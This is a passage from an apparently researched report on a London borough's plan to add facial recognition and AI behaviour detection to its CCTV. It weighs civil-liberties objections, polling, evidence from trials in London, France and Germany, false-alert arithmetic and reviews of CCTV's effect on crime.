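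Sarah Lasoye, programme manager at the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, told Liberty Investigates that councils had introduced facial recognition without the "knowledge or informed consent" of their communities. She was responding to the cases of North Tyneside and Preston, neither of which consulted the public first. The charge of secrecy applies less to Hammersmith and Fulham's facial recognition, which the cabinet approved openly and the council announced, than to its behaviour detection, which the public learned about from a campaign group's documents.

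The Green MP Siân Berry found "something even more sinister" in councils building both facial recognition and AI into public camera networks than in police and private companies using them. Berry did not say why, but one possible reason is that a council may be a resident's landlord as well as the operator of the cameras outside their door, which gives it more ways to act on what it sees. North Tyneside's council, for example, has put many of its cameras in housing blocks to deal with anti-social behaviour, and one of its documents lists tracking "suspicious persons and activity" among their uses.

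### Objections to facial recognition

Some of the best-known criticism of the borough's plan is only about identifying people, so it does not apply to using cameras to detect falls. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told the BBC that live cameras would subject residents to "24-hour real-time identity checks". When the Metropolitan Police announced more fixed cameras in June 2026, Jack Coulson of Big Brother Watch (2026) described them as a "digital police line-up" that people would have to join to visit busy parts of London.

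Chaggar also asked whether the council would use the technology against fly-tippers, people who dump rubbish illegally, or to enforce parking fines. The question about fly-tippers had some basis, because the council's announcement says that its existing cameras help to track them every day and that it was exploring drones for the same purpose. The council has not proposed using facial recognition against fly-tippers. But Rowan Ree, the cabinet member for finance, had said that the council would use "any tools that we can get our hands on" against crime, an attitude that leads campaigners to ask for written limits.

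In September 2025 Chaggar complained that there was no legislation and that a legal challenge was under way. The challenge has since failed in the High Court. Legislation has been promised but not passed. *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (Inside Croydon, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said a law would set "parameters and principles" for police use. *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026) quotes Akiko Hart, director of the civil liberties organisation Liberty, calling on the Met to pause its use of LFR until the rules are in place. Hart was speaking about police cameras, but a pause would also affect the council's 20 live cameras, which need police support. It would not affect behaviour detection on the other 500.

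Several objections apply to both technologies, though in different ways.

| Concern | Facial recognition | Behaviour detection |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The software mistakes one person for another | The software mistakes a harmless act for a harmful one |
| Monitoring without suspicion | It compares every visible face with a watchlist | It scores the movements of everyone in view |
| Lawful conduct that people might give up | Going to a protest or another place where they would rather stay anonymous | Lingering, running or shouting |
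| Who can be singled out correctly | Only people on the watchlist | Anyone whose movements fit the rule |

### Whether ordinary CCTV is worse

Fraser Sampson, a former UK Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, thinks campaigners are objecting to the wrong technology. In Biometric Update's *As London expands CCTV network, critics express concerns of overreach*, he argues that CCTV is "far, far more intrusive" than live facial recognition. He says of facial recognition, "If it isn't looking for you, it doesn't even know you," whereas ordinary cameras record everybody, and the authorities may keep the recordings for months or years and share them.

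The way police handle LFR data gives this some support. The British Transport Police say they immediately delete images of people who do not match their watchlist. If so, walking past one of those cameras leaves less of a record than walking past an ordinary council camera.

Sampson's reasoning supports the 500 upgraded cameras much less. He objects to CCTV because of the stored record, and automatic searching and RFR would make that record far easier to use. His defence of LFR also doesn't apply to behaviour detection, which has no watchlist and so cannot rule people out for not being on one.

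He also said that if people do not trust the police with new technology, "the problem isn't the technology". That seems only partly right. Trust matters a great deal, but a trustworthy operator with a poor detector would still send patrols to the wrong people.

### Acceptance with conditions

Many people in local government accept the technology but want conditions on it. By January 2026, the Local Government Association's safer and stronger communities committee was considering a paper on public sector cameras, according to the association's *Policing White Paper* (2026). The committee later expressed concern about privacy, civil liberties and "disproportionate impacts", Liberty Investigates reported. It proposed guidance encouraging councillors to "consult communities on use of surveillance, especially where AI or facial recognition is trialled". The guidance would not be binding, but it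 would come from councils' own representatives, who are not generally hostile to council cameras.

The LGA's consultation response goes further on behaviour detection than most campaigners have. The government had asked whether a new law should cover "inferential" technology, which infers a person's emotions or actions from their body and its movements. Software that flags aggression fits that description closely. The LGA favoured including inferential technology and said its use by law enforcement could significantly affect privacy and civil liberties. It also wanted some uses to need permission from an independent body, such as new or experimental applications whose accuracy and bias are not yet well understood.

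Two of the LGA's other answers would be awkward for Hammersmith and Fulham. The LGA thinks that intrusive technology should be reserved for serious harm and not used for "low-level or routine activities", which would exclude much anti-social behaviour. It also warned that a law covering only law enforcement would allow councils not to comply, which could undermine public confidence. It asked for funding to cover the cost of any new rules that councils had to follow.

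The London Assembly has been more supportive, though only of police LFR. On 2 July 2026 it voted 14 to 3 for a motion supporting the Metropolitan Police's continued use of the technology "when deployed lawfully and transparently" (London Assembly, *Live Facial Recognition*, 2026). Members acknowledged that many Londoners had legitimate concerns but considered the existing safeguards robust. They asked the mayor and the police commissioner to write to every borough to reassure councils and ask whether they supported LFR in their areas.

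Some London councillors oppose police use of facial recognition. In Newham, in east London, the cabinet member for community safety opposed its use in the borough, as Virdee explained in *Statement on the use of facial recognition technology in Newham*, but the police went ahead anyway. Hammersmith and Fulham's council, by contrast, wants live cameras and has to persuade the police to support them.

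### The full council's unanimous vote

The cabinet consists of councillors from the ruling party, so its approval in September 2025 didn't show whether the opposition supported the plan. Better evidence comes from a debate among all the borough's councillors, in which Harvey moved a motion in support of the investment. Hammersmith & Fulham Council's *Special Motion 2* records that the motion passed unanimously after 36 minutes. The debate most likely took place between the cabinet decision and the election of May 2026, because the motion treats the £3.2 million programme as settled and Harvey was still leading for Labour on the subject.

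The local parties did not split over the cameras in the vote. The Conservatives backed the motion even though Labour had included a jibe about their opposition to the creation of the Law Enforcement Team. Seven Labour councillors and three from the opposition spoke before the vote. One of the Labour speakers, Lisa Homan, now holds the community safety brief.

The councillors knew that they were supporting facial recognition, because the motion mentions both the live cameras and retrospective searching. It does not mention behaviour detection, aggression or falls, and it describes the upgrade of the 500 cameras only as a way to allow "better retrospective searching of footage to solve crimes". That concerns what operators do after an event, and is narrower than the list of functions in the cabinet report. The vote is therefore good evidence of cross-party support for the investment and for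 facial recognition, but it does not show whether councillors would have supported or opposed software that judges how people behave.

The motion ends with an assurance that advanced tools "will go hand in hand with robust policies, transparency and oversight". On paper, this puts the council close to those who accept the technology under conditions. They differ mainly on timing. The LGA committee wants councils to consult when they try out AI, and Liberty wants a law before the police continue with LFR, while the council's wording allows the technology and the safeguards to be introduced together. The council could easily have begun to act on its assurance by publishing the list of functions it had asked its supplier for.

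### What Londoners think

The most relevant recent poll covers London as a whole and asks about facial recognition. The polling company Opinium carried it out in 2026 for Face Int, a business that sells facial verification and calls itself "privacy-first". These are the results given by Jaffer (2026), in *'Orwellian mass surveillance'*:

| View of facial recognition | Share of respondents in Greater London |
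|---|---|
| Want the public to have a say in how it is used | 72% |
| Support some use by police | 70% |
| Worry that errors could lead to the arrest of innocent people | Two-thirds |
| Are concerned about how images of faces will be stored | 62% |
| Want it used only with a clear public benefit and strong safeguards | More than half |
| See a risk of racial bias | Half |

Jaffer's article gives neither the number of respondents nor the wording of the questions, so the figures are best read as a rough guide. Few people would reject "a say" if a pollster offered it, and "some use" could mean anything from finding a murderer to scanning every shopper. The client also had a commercial interest in the finding that people want facial recognition with careful safeguards.

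The poll results fit neither campaign very well. Chaggar responded that the "vast majority" of people opposed the police experimenting on them without their say. The poll does show that people want a say, but it also shows 70% support for some police use. Supporters of LFR cannot treat that 70% as approval of any particular scheme, because most respondents attached conditions. The typical respondent's view seems closest to the LGA's.

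None of this measures opinion on behaviour detection, on council-run cameras, or in Hammersmith and Fulham. People might like behaviour detection more than facial recognition because it need not identify them, or less because it could flag anybody. There is even less local evidence, and two BBC interviews cannot represent the borough's more than 180,000 residents. Besides Annie, the BBC spoke to Liah Opah, 19, who was "really happy" about the plan and said it would reassure people who felt unsafe on the borough's streets.

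### Where the two sides part

Part of the disagreement is about facts. The council's case depends on software being able to detect trouble on a busy street without overwhelming operators with false alerts, and Big Brother Watch expects that it cannot. If the group is right, the case for behaviour detection largely fails, but the council could still argue for searching recordings, because an operator can use a search tool without relying on the software to interpret a shove. The council's case also depends on faster alerts and searches leading to fewer crimes or more convictions. Even with excellent alerts, a control room might have no patrol to send, and the council itself cites the shortage of police in its argument for the plan. The sides also disagree about whether mistakes would affect the population evenly or mostly affect people the authorities already watch closely.

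Better data would not settle the rest of the disagreement. Even if the software made no mistakes, Garbett's principle would still count against it, because it would examine thousands of people whom nobody suspected of anything. Someone who shares Cowan's priorities might answer that a person loses nothing when a computer scores their walk home and no human sees the result. The software will surely make mistakes, so people also have to decide how many unwarranted approaches by a patrol they would accept for each assault that a patrol interrupts. That is hard to decide on someone else's behalf, particularly if the people stopped are not the people protected.

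They also disagree about who may give permission. For the council, a public vote by elected members was enough, and no party objected. The LGA committee wants councils to ask residents as well, and Liberty wants Parliament to act before the police go any further with facial recognition. Behaviour detection has the weakest claim to consent by any of these standards, since councillors could not have learned from the cabinet report or the motion that it was part of the plan.

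## Whether the software can recognise aggression and suspicious behaviour

On short test clips, the best software now correctly distinguishes fights from harmless scenes about 95% of the time. There is much less evidence from real streets and stations. The trial with the most detailed public figures, in France, did not cover fights, and the German police forces that use software to detect them have published few results. Because fights are rare on a street, even a very low error rate on ordinary scenes can produce many more false alerts than real ones.

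### Scores on test collections

Researchers compare detectors on shared collections of labelled video. Sultani and colleagues gathered the surveillance videos in UCF-Crime. Developers train on 1,610 of them and test on the other 290, in which people have marked the frames that show an event (*Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection*, 2026). XD-Violence is larger, at 217 hours, but its 4,754 videos include films and online clips as well as surveillance footage (*Enhancing Weakly Supervised Multimodal Video Anomaly Detection through Text Guidance*, 2026). RWF-2000 consists of short surveillance-style clips, half of which show fights.

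Recent scores on all three datasets look high, though the percentages measure different things. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026) lists π-VAD at 90.33% on UCF-Crime. *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports 89.37% on UCF-Crime and 87.18% on XD-Violence for its own method. *RefineVAD* (2025) lists a 2024 method at 88.21% on XD-Violence. On RWF-2000, *Short-Window Sliding Learning for Real-Time Violence Detection via LLM-based Auto-Labeling* (2025) reached 95.25%, barely above an earlier 95.2%.

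| Collection | High recent score | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 90.33% | Area under the curve: how often a frame from an incident scores higher than an ordinary frame |
| XD-Violence | 88.21% | Average precision: precision averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient |
| RWF-2000 | 95.25% | Accuracy: the share of clips that get the right label |

Accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret. At 95.25% accuracy, the software mislabels 4.75% of clips. If its errors fall evenly on fights and harmless clips, it flags nearly one harmless clip in 20. This matters little in a collection where half the clips are fights, because most of the flagged clips are still fights.

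A detector can have a high area under the curve and still raise many false alerts. Suppose it scores every incident above 90% of ordinary frames but below the remaining 10%, which perhaps show people dancing or running for a bus. Its area under the curve is 90%, about the same as the best result on UCF-Crime. Yet any threshold low enough to catch a single incident would also flag at least a tenth of all ordinary footage. Real detectors are unlikely to fail in exactly this way, but the area under the curve alone can't rule this out. Average precision takes false alerts into account, but it depends on how common violence is in the test videos, and violence is far more common in XD-Violence than on King Street.

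Progress on UCF-Crime has been slow. *RefineVAD* gives Sultani and colleagues' 2018 method a score of 84.14%, probably because somebody re-ran it with newer image features. By that figure, other improvements have added about six percentage points in eight years.

Systems light enough to run cheaply can also be much less accurate than the record holders. *Vi-SAFE* (2025) presents a detector suited to small computers near the camera, with an accuracy of 88.0% on RWF-2000. A council connecting 500 cameras at no more than £3,000 each may have to choose a system closer to this one than to the most accurate.

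None of the three collections has a category for suspicious behaviour. Their closest categories are completed events such as fighting, robbery and arson, so even a perfect score would not show whether the software can recognise suspicious behaviour.

### Cameras the software was not trained on

A detector can do well on a collection of clips partly by learning its peculiarities, such as a typical camera angle or picture quality. The model that scored 95.25% on RWF-2000 had trained on other clips from RWF-2000 and on two further collections. A stricter test uses footage from collections the model has not trained on. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Surveillance with Cross-Dataset Violence Detection and Decentralized Evidence Governance* (2026) describes such a test, using 6,105 clips from three collections. The researchers finalise the model before testing it on the collections they held back, so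 the test footage cannot influence the training.

Getting the software to work outside the laboratory is harder still. A French law of May 2023 let public bodies try out analytics on live footage of large events, including the 2024 Olympics, and set up an independent committee, the Comité d’évaluation, to assess the results. The committee reported in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025) that results at real sites differed from those in the laboratory tests before purchase. The software raised more false alerts the further a camera was from the scene. Operators had calibrated it in fine weather, and when heavy rain came at the start of the Games they had to turn the analysis off on some cameras. The software did worse at night, and worse in open spaces than in station corridors.

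Hammersmith and Fulham would face most of these difficulties, because it plans to analyse pictures from existing street cameras, which were positioned for human viewers. Mounting a camera high up protects it from vandals, but the French operators found that it also made detection less precise. TfL had a similar problem with station cameras that were about 20 years old, and concluded that a wider scheme might have to move some cameras or add new ones. The borough's equipment is much newer, so picture quality should be less of an obstacle than height and angle.

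### Trials in London and France

At Willesden Green, where TfL had settled for detecting raised arms as a substitute for aggression, the software raised 66 raised-arm alerts in a year, including some that staff triggered deliberately in simulations. If all 24 cameras were used to detect raised arms, 500 cameras would produce about four alerts a day at the same rate, which a control room could handle. But nobody reported workplace violence at the station during the trial, so TfL could not find out whether a real attack would trigger the alert.

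TfL switched off the function for detecting unfolded bikes and e-scooters after it had raised 644 alerts, partly because it confused e-scooters with children's scooters. TfL also disabled the litter alert, which was very accurate, because staff found it so irritating. The whole system produced over 44,000 alerts, more than half of them about fare evasion. Supervisors received over 19,000, or about 55 a day. TfL did not publish how many of those the supervisors marked as invalid, so the trial gives no overall share of false alerts.

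The French trial does give such shares. Its main operators were the Paris police headquarters, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport company RATP and the city of Cannes. They looked for crowding, abandoned objects, people in closed areas, movement in the wrong direction and a few other things, but not for fights.

| Operator and function | Alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
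| RATP, people in closed areas (Olympics) | 1,546 | 324 | 21% |
| RATP, abandoned objects (Olympics) | 193 | 151 | 78% |
| RATP, crowd density (Olympics) | 346 | 41 | 12% |
| SNCF, people in closed areas (six events) | 893 | 233 | 26% |
| SNCF, abandoned objects (six events) | 629 | 423 | 67% |
| Paris police, crowd density (Paralympics) | 401 | 42 | 10% |

The software did best at tasks close to plain measurement, such as counting people or detecting when someone crossed a line. Detecting abandoned objects takes more interpretation, because the software has to determine whether a bag's owner is nearby. Recognising aggression takes still more, so the results for abandoned objects are probably a better guide to how well the software would recognise it, though only a rough one.

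Results for fall detection, another function that Big Brother Watch disclosed, are mixed. TfL said its system had detected several falls. The Comité d'évaluation judged the French results for people on the ground after a fall "very unsatisfactory". The Paris police dropped the function before the operational phase because the software mistook objects of a similar size for people. In Cannes, it mistook a pavement for somebody lying down. TfL had trained its system on falls staged in the same station and seen by the same cameras. A council that buys a standard fall detector for 500 different street views should expect results closer to the French ones unless its supplier does a lot of local work.

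Even correct alerts were rarely useful. The committee distinguished technical false alerts, where the software was wrong, from operational ones, where it was right but nobody needed to know, such as when it detected a maintenance worker on the tracks. During the Olympics, RATP's system raised 2,085 alerts for the three functions in the table. About 75% were technically correct, but RATP judged only 14 of them, or 0.7% of all alerts, operationally relevant. The committee attributed this partly to the exceptional number of police and staff already on site. Shepherd's Bush would have far fewer on an ordinary night, so alerts there could be more useful.

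In Cannes, the software raised 37,194 alarms during the film festival. Operators dealt with 25,639 of them, and none required anyone to go to the scene. The results improved at later events, once the city had chosen lower cameras, raised the threshold and given the supplier more time. At the Christmas market, the software flagged a sword as a weapon, and the police who went to check found that it was a blunt katana somebody had won at a fairground stall.

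The trial produced little evidence about what share of real events the software detected. To count missed events, people would have had to watch all the footage, or a sample of it, and compare what they saw with the alerts. The Comité d’évaluation had repeatedly asked for sampling, but only some operators did any. Some operators had also set their thresholds high to reduce the number of alerts. RATP received no alerts for sudden crowd movements during the Olympics, which could mean that no such movements occurred or that the setting was too strict.

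French politicians extended the scheme anyway. In February 2025, a summary from the French Sénat called the results too limited to justify either keeping the system permanently or abandoning it, but noted that its users were unanimously in favour. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), Parliament first extended the experiment to 2027, then in 2026 extended it to 2030 and allowed its use around buildings and public places at particular risk as well as at events. La Quadrature du Net campaigns against the technology, but its account is specific and cites the articles of the law. The extensions reflect a political judgement that the tool is worth pursuing, made without much new evidence of accuracy.

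### Police trials in Germany

The system in Mannheim, in south-west Germany, comes closest to what Big Brother Watch described. Police there have worked since December 2018 with the Fraunhofer Society, a research organisation, on software that looks for hitting, kicking and strangling. Schwarzbeck (2026) reports in *Was man zum Verhaltensscanner in Berlin wissen sollte* that the software distinguishes 15 kinds of behaviour, including dancing, hugging and cycling, so that it can separate harmless movements from violent ones.

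The software has not always recognised behaviour correctly. AlgorithmWatch's *In Mannheim, an automated system reports hugs to the police* was written when Hamburg had just begun testing the same software. In it, Markus Müller of Fraunhofer said that officers had at first switched the feature off because it flagged so many movements. By the time of the article, it was flagging hugs as strangling. Müller did not think this was necessarily a problem, since a stranger's hug from behind may be unwelcome and an officer can check. That is reasonable for a single alert, but it also makes the software almost impossible to fault, because any hug it flags might have been an assault.

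In late 2023 the state's interior ministry told members of the state parliament that the system's results were "very reliable and robust" (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, *Projekt „Intelligente Videoüberwachung“ in Mannheim kurz vor dem Abschluss*, 2023). In the same answer it said that the police used alarms only to develop the software and did not log them in a standard way, so nobody could compare them with real incidents. The ministry had no experience of live use. It may have had good informal reasons for its confidence, but it had no figures to support it.

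In the project's eighth year, Kurz asked the Mannheim police how many alarms the software had raised in 2025 and got no answer (*10.000 Filme für ein Hallelujah*, 2026). The software now analyses pictures from 59 of the city's 72 cameras around the clock. Officers have acted in 2,000 training films and plan to reach 10,000. The police have acknowledged daily false alarms and once put the daily error rate in the "lower double digits". Kurz takes this to mean that perhaps 10% or 20% of alerts are false. That would be a precision of 80% or more, which would be impressive, but the claim is hard to use without the number of alerts or a definition of an error. The ministry promised an evaluation with scientific involvement for early 2027, which could be the best evidence yet on detecting violence in the street.

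Hamburg's police tried the Mannheim software for three months in 2023, using four cameras on the Hansaplatz, a square near the main station. They wanted to know whether models trained in one city would work in another, so they gave the models no further training. Euro Security reported that the software looked for hitting, kicking, pushing and groups of onlookers, and that officers at the local station decided what to do about each alert. According to Aussiedlerbote's *Hamburg*, a German Press Agency report, the software identified eleven incidents of interest to the police, and the city's interior ministry considered the software's value established. Real incidents are better evidence than acted ones, but without the numbers of false alerts and missed incidents, these eleven can't be used to calculate the software's precision or sensitivity.

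A separate trial in Hamburg shows that reported figures can be unreliable. The city's underground operator has tested software in two stations for five purposes, including detecting fights. In April 2026 the city government reported a detection rate of 100% and a false-alert rate of 0% for overcrowded and empty platforms. In October a manager told a parliamentary committee that some of the zeros were not percentages but related to times the operator had measured. Kurz (2026), in *Jetzt noch mehr Verhaltensscanner-Kameras*, also notes that the first phase has no final report. The operator still plans to add a third station early next year.

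Berlin began continuous behaviour analysis in late October 2026 with 30 cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy junction (Schwarzbeck, 2026, *Kreisverkehr der Kontrolle*). It is too early for results. Unlike Mannheim, Berlin has no list of the behaviours its software should detect, which will make any results harder to judge.

It would be hard to tell whether software can recognise suspicious behaviour even if the missing figures were available. People who replay a recording can usually agree on whether somebody threw a punch, but they can't confirm that a man who looked as if he was choosing a victim meant to attack anyone. If he goes home without approaching anyone, he may have been harmless, or a patrol that arrived early may have deterred him. Trials can therefore measure only observable substitutes for intent. TfL's software, for example, raised 1,953 alerts for people who sat on a bench for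 longer than ten minutes. Timing them could confirm that the alerts were correct, but it would not show what any of those people intended.

### The effect of rare incidents

The base rate, which is how often the target behaviour occurs in the footage, strongly affects precision. A worked example for 500 cameras shows this, though all its inputs are assumptions.

Cut each camera's footage into one-minute windows. This gives 500 × 24 × 60 = 720,000 windows a day. Suppose that 20 of them contain a real incident, that the software has a sensitivity of 90%, and that it raises a false alert in 0.1% of the other windows. Then:

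**precision = (s × I) ÷ (s × I + f × (W − I))**

Here, s is the sensitivity, I is the number of windows with an incident, f is the share of ordinary windows that raise a false alert, and W is the total number of windows. The software detects 0.9 × 20 = 18 incidents and raises 0.001 × 719,980, or about 720, false alerts. Precision is therefore 18 ÷ 738, or about 2.4%. Operators get an alert about every two minutes, day and night.

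The result depends heavily on f:

| Ordinary windows that raise a false alert | False alerts a day | Precision | Average time between alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75% | about 34,200 | 0.05% | 2.5 seconds |
| 0.1% | about 720 | 2.4% | 2 minutes |
| 0.01% | about 72 | 20% | 16 minutes |
| 0.0025% | about 18 | 50% | 40 minutes |

The first row uses the error rate implied by the best score on RWF-2000, assuming errors are equally common for fights and harmless clips. A control room would never run the software that way. It would raise the threshold and miss more fights, but the published accuracy doesn't show how many more. For half of its alerts to be correct, the software could raise only one false alert per camera every four weeks, which would be hard to achieve outside a pub.

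Twenty incidents a day is a guess, but German figures suggest it is the right order of magnitude. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg paper says that police observers in Mannheim, working without alerts from the software, noticed 552 relevant incidents in the first ten months of 2023. Mannheim had about 70 cameras, so the same rate on 500 would be 13 a day. Hamburg's eleven incidents in three months on four cameras scale up to about 15 a day. Both cities had put their cameras in places with a lot of crime, so a typical street in Hammersmith and Fulham may have fewer incidents. But both counts leave out whatever the observers or the software missed.

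Precision also depends on what counts as an incident. If shouting matches count as aggression and there are 200 incidents a day, precision at a false-alert rate of 0.1% rises from 2.4% to 20%, even though the software hasn't improved. Operators would then receive 180 alerts a day that are correct under this definition, but most would probably not need a patrol.

False alerts would also come in bursts. The borough has three professional football grounds, and a jubilant crowd leaving one of them could set off dozens at once, just when operators were busiest.

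Behaviour detection could still work. TfL's raised-arms alert was rare enough to be manageable, and alerts from a narrow rule on well-chosen cameras could be too. But the calculation shows that a supplier's accuracy figure is of little use without the number of false alerts per camera per day.

### Whether a human check solves the problem

Supporters can answer that operators would dismiss the false alerts. Operators would have time to do this, since checking 738 alerts a day at 20 seconds each would take about four hours, spread over all shifts. The greater worry is the effect on their judgement of seeing 40 false alerts for each real one.

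Alarm fatigue means that people who receive many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding. In a laboratory experiment by James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995), most participants responded to alarms about as often as they expected the alarms to be true. If control-room staff did the same at a precision of 2.4%, they would respond to about one alert in 40. Clicking on a clip is easier than interrupting another task, so the real figure would surely be higher. But staff who look at a clip could still miss what it shows. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

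The trials found similar problems. Supervisors at Willesden Green acknowledged just over 60% of the alerts from TfL's system, and fewer towards the end. Some responded hours or days late, so TfL set the system to close alerts automatically after an hour. Night staff asked for every alert except the one for people on the track to be turned off while the station was closed. Supervisors had other work and didn't have to use the system, so operators paid to watch CCTV might do better, though the operators in Cannes, whose job was to monitor cameras, still left nearly a third of the festival's alarms unprocessed.

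People can also trust software too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events the aid didn't flag, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Participants without the aid did better at monitoring. Schwarzbeck expects automation bias to make officers in Berlin more likely to order a check than to dismiss an alert.

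The alert threshold probably affects whether alarm fatigue or automation bias is the bigger problem. If most alerts are false, alarm fatigue makes operators more likely to dismiss real ones. If the council sets a strict threshold and most alerts are real, automation bias may lead operators to stop looking at cameras that have not raised an alert. They would then be less likely than they are now to see fights that the software misses.

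The design of the screen may also matter. The software in the French trial showed operators what kind of event it had detected but did not mark it on the picture. RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF preferred not to have one, so that staff would analyse the scene themselves without being influenced by it. SNCF's approach takes longer but gives a more independent check.

The council's point that operators cannot watch every camera is a strong reply to all this, because without software they miss most of what happens on the cameras they aren't watching. SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen video operators. In Hammersmith and Fulham, three operators with 20 screens each would see at most 3% of the network. If they chose cameras at random, they would on average see less than one of the example's 20 daily incidents. Software that flagged 18 would still be a great improvement, even if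 tired operators dismissed half of those alerts.

Operators choose which cameras to watch based on where trouble tends to start, and calls from the public and the police direct them to much of the rest. The useful measure of the software is therefore the number of incidents it detects that nobody would otherwise have reported in time. In the French trial, the Comité d’évaluation counted only one such intervention for the Paris police, and four for SNCF during the Olympics and Paralympics. Heavy policing partly explains these low numbers. The software might detect more in a borough with fewer patrols, but the borough would also have fewer people to send. SNCF did not use the software in stations where staff could not arrive quickly enough to act on an alert.

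### What the borough would need to measure

The council could settle most of these questions with a few months of testing. It would first have to define what each function should detect, clearly enough that two people watching the same clip would usually agree. "A person strikes, kicks or pushes another with force" would meet that standard. "Suspicious behaviour" is too vague, and if the council could not define it more precisely, that would be a good reason not to buy the function.

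Sensitivity would take the most work to measure. At 20 incidents a day across 500 cameras, a reviewer would have to watch about 60,000 hours of randomly chosen footage to find 100 incidents. It would be much quicker to start with incidents known from other sources, such as emergency calls, the Law Enforcement Team's records and hospital reports of assaults, and check which of them the software had flagged. These sources leave out fights that nobody reported, so the council would also need reviewers to watch a smaller sample in full, mostly from busy places late at night. Staged fights would help to test cameras with few real incidents.

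The number of incidents matters because small samples can mislead. If the software caught 18 of 20 incidents, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. If it caught 90 of 100, the range would narrow to about 83% to 94%.

False alerts are easier to count because each one leaves a record. The council would need the number per camera per day, including alerts that operators never opened, broken down by function, place and hour. It should count technical errors separately from correct alerts that needed no action. An average across the network could hide a few cameras that produce most of the false alerts, and switching off those cameras might do more good than changing the threshold everywhere.

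To measure what the software adds, the council could run it for some weeks, recording alerts without showing them to operators. It could then compare the alerts with the control room's log to see which incidents only the software flagged and which only the staff noticed. The comparison should include times, because an alert that arrives after someone has phoned the police adds little. In a second phase, the council could show operators the alerts and check whether operators still found as many incidents on their own.

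The operators' checks need a separate test. During normal shifts, supervisors could slip recorded clips with known outcomes into the queue, including real assaults and convincing play-fights. They would count how often operators dismissed an assault or requested a patrol for a play-fight. Using the same clips at the start and end of a shift would show whether either mistake became more common, and so whether Hammersmith and Fulham should change the operators at the screens every two hours, as police in Mannheim do.

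## Whether the cameras would reduce crime or help convict offenders

On average, CCTV reduces crime modestly. The evidence is fairly good for vehicle crime and theft but weak for violence, and it comes from comparing places with and without cameras. Hammersmith and Fulham already has the cameras, so its council needs to know how much the software would add. There is very little evidence on that.

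### Four possible benefits

| Possible benefit | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fewer offences on streets with the software than on similar streets without it |
| Faster response | Less time between the start of an incident and somebody's arrival, and fewer or milder injuries |
| Identification afterwards | A larger share of offences ending in a charge or conviction |
| Help for people who have fallen or are in danger | People found sooner, including some whom nobody else had reported |

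According to *Surveillance cameras and crime*, a review of experiments, researchers most often explain deterrence by how certain potential offenders think punishment is. An upgraded camera looks the same as before, so the software can deter only people who have heard about it or know someone it helped to catch. The council therefore has a practical reason to publicise what the cameras detect. Even then, drunk people about to fight outside a pub are unlikely to be thinking about the software.

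Fall detection can help people without involving the police. On a busy pavement a passer-by would probably call an ambulance anyway, so most of the benefit would come on empty streets at night. It might help only a few people a year, but that could matter a great deal if one of them was having a heart attack.

### The council's arrest figures

Hammersmith & Fulham Council says its cameras "contributed to" 754 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in 2024 and helped with another 634 from January to August 2025. The monthly average rose by about a quarter, from about 63 to 79. More cameras, more police operations, more crime or fuller record-keeping could each explain the increase.

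The council's announcement does not define what counts as a contribution to an arrest. Suppose an operator sees someone snatch a phone, radios a description to the police and follows the thief on camera until officers catch him. Without the cameras, he would probably have got away. In another case, a security guard detains a shoplifter, the police arrest her, and an officer asks for the footage the next day. That arrest would have happened anyway, though the footage may help in court. The council could reasonably count both, so the total does not show how many arrests depended on the cameras. To estimate that, the council would have to record how the cameras helped in each case and what other leads the police had.

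Matthew Ashby (2017) analysed 251,195 crimes recorded on Britain's railways by the British Transport Police and found that investigators judged CCTV useful in 29% of them. For most types of crime, police solved a larger share of cases with useful footage than of cases without it. Part of the difference may arise because crimes that leave good footage, such as an assault on a crowded platform, also have witnesses. Still, the study is reasonable evidence that recordings help investigations. This supports the council's plan to make recordings faster to search, but has no bearing on whether software should flag aggression.

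The arrest totals don't show how many people were convicted, because police release some suspects without charge, prosecutors drop some cases, and courts acquit some defendants. The council mentions individual cases, such as the West Kensington shooting, but gives no total for convictions. To count them, it would need outcomes from the police and the courts, often a year or more after the arrest. Guilty pleas would also be worth recording, since clear footage can persuade a defendant not to contest the case.

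All 1,388 arrests came before the cabinet approved the AI upgrade, so they are useful mainly as a baseline, provided the council keeps counting arrests the same way.

### What reviews of CCTV have found

The best-known review covers 40 years of research. Piza, Welsh and colleagues (2019), in *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, combined 76 evaluations, each of which compared crime before and after in an area with cameras and an area without. Their measure is a relative effect size:

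**relative effect size = (B ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ a)**

The result is (B ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ a), where B and A are the numbers of crimes in the camera area before and after the cameras were installed, and b and a are the numbers for the comparison area over the same periods. If crime falls from 200 to 160 in the camera area and from 200 to 180 in the comparison area, the result is 1.25 ÷ 1.11, or about 1.13. A result above 1 means crime fell more, or rose less, in the camera area. Dividing 1 by the result gives 0.89, which means the camera area had 11% less crime than if its crime had changed at the same rate as the comparison area's.

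Gaffney, Jolliffe and White (2023), in *CCTV Toolkit technical report*, set out the results in detail for the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence. The percentages in this table come from the division just described:

| Type of evaluation or crime | Evaluations | Relative effect size (95% confidence interval) | Change in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 76 | 1.14 (1.07 to 1.22) | −12% |
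| United Kingdom | 34 | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.41) | −21% |
| Car parks | 8 | 1.59 (1.05 to 2.39) | −37% |
| Vehicle crime | 23 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.34) | −14% |
| Property crime | 22 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.32) | −14% |
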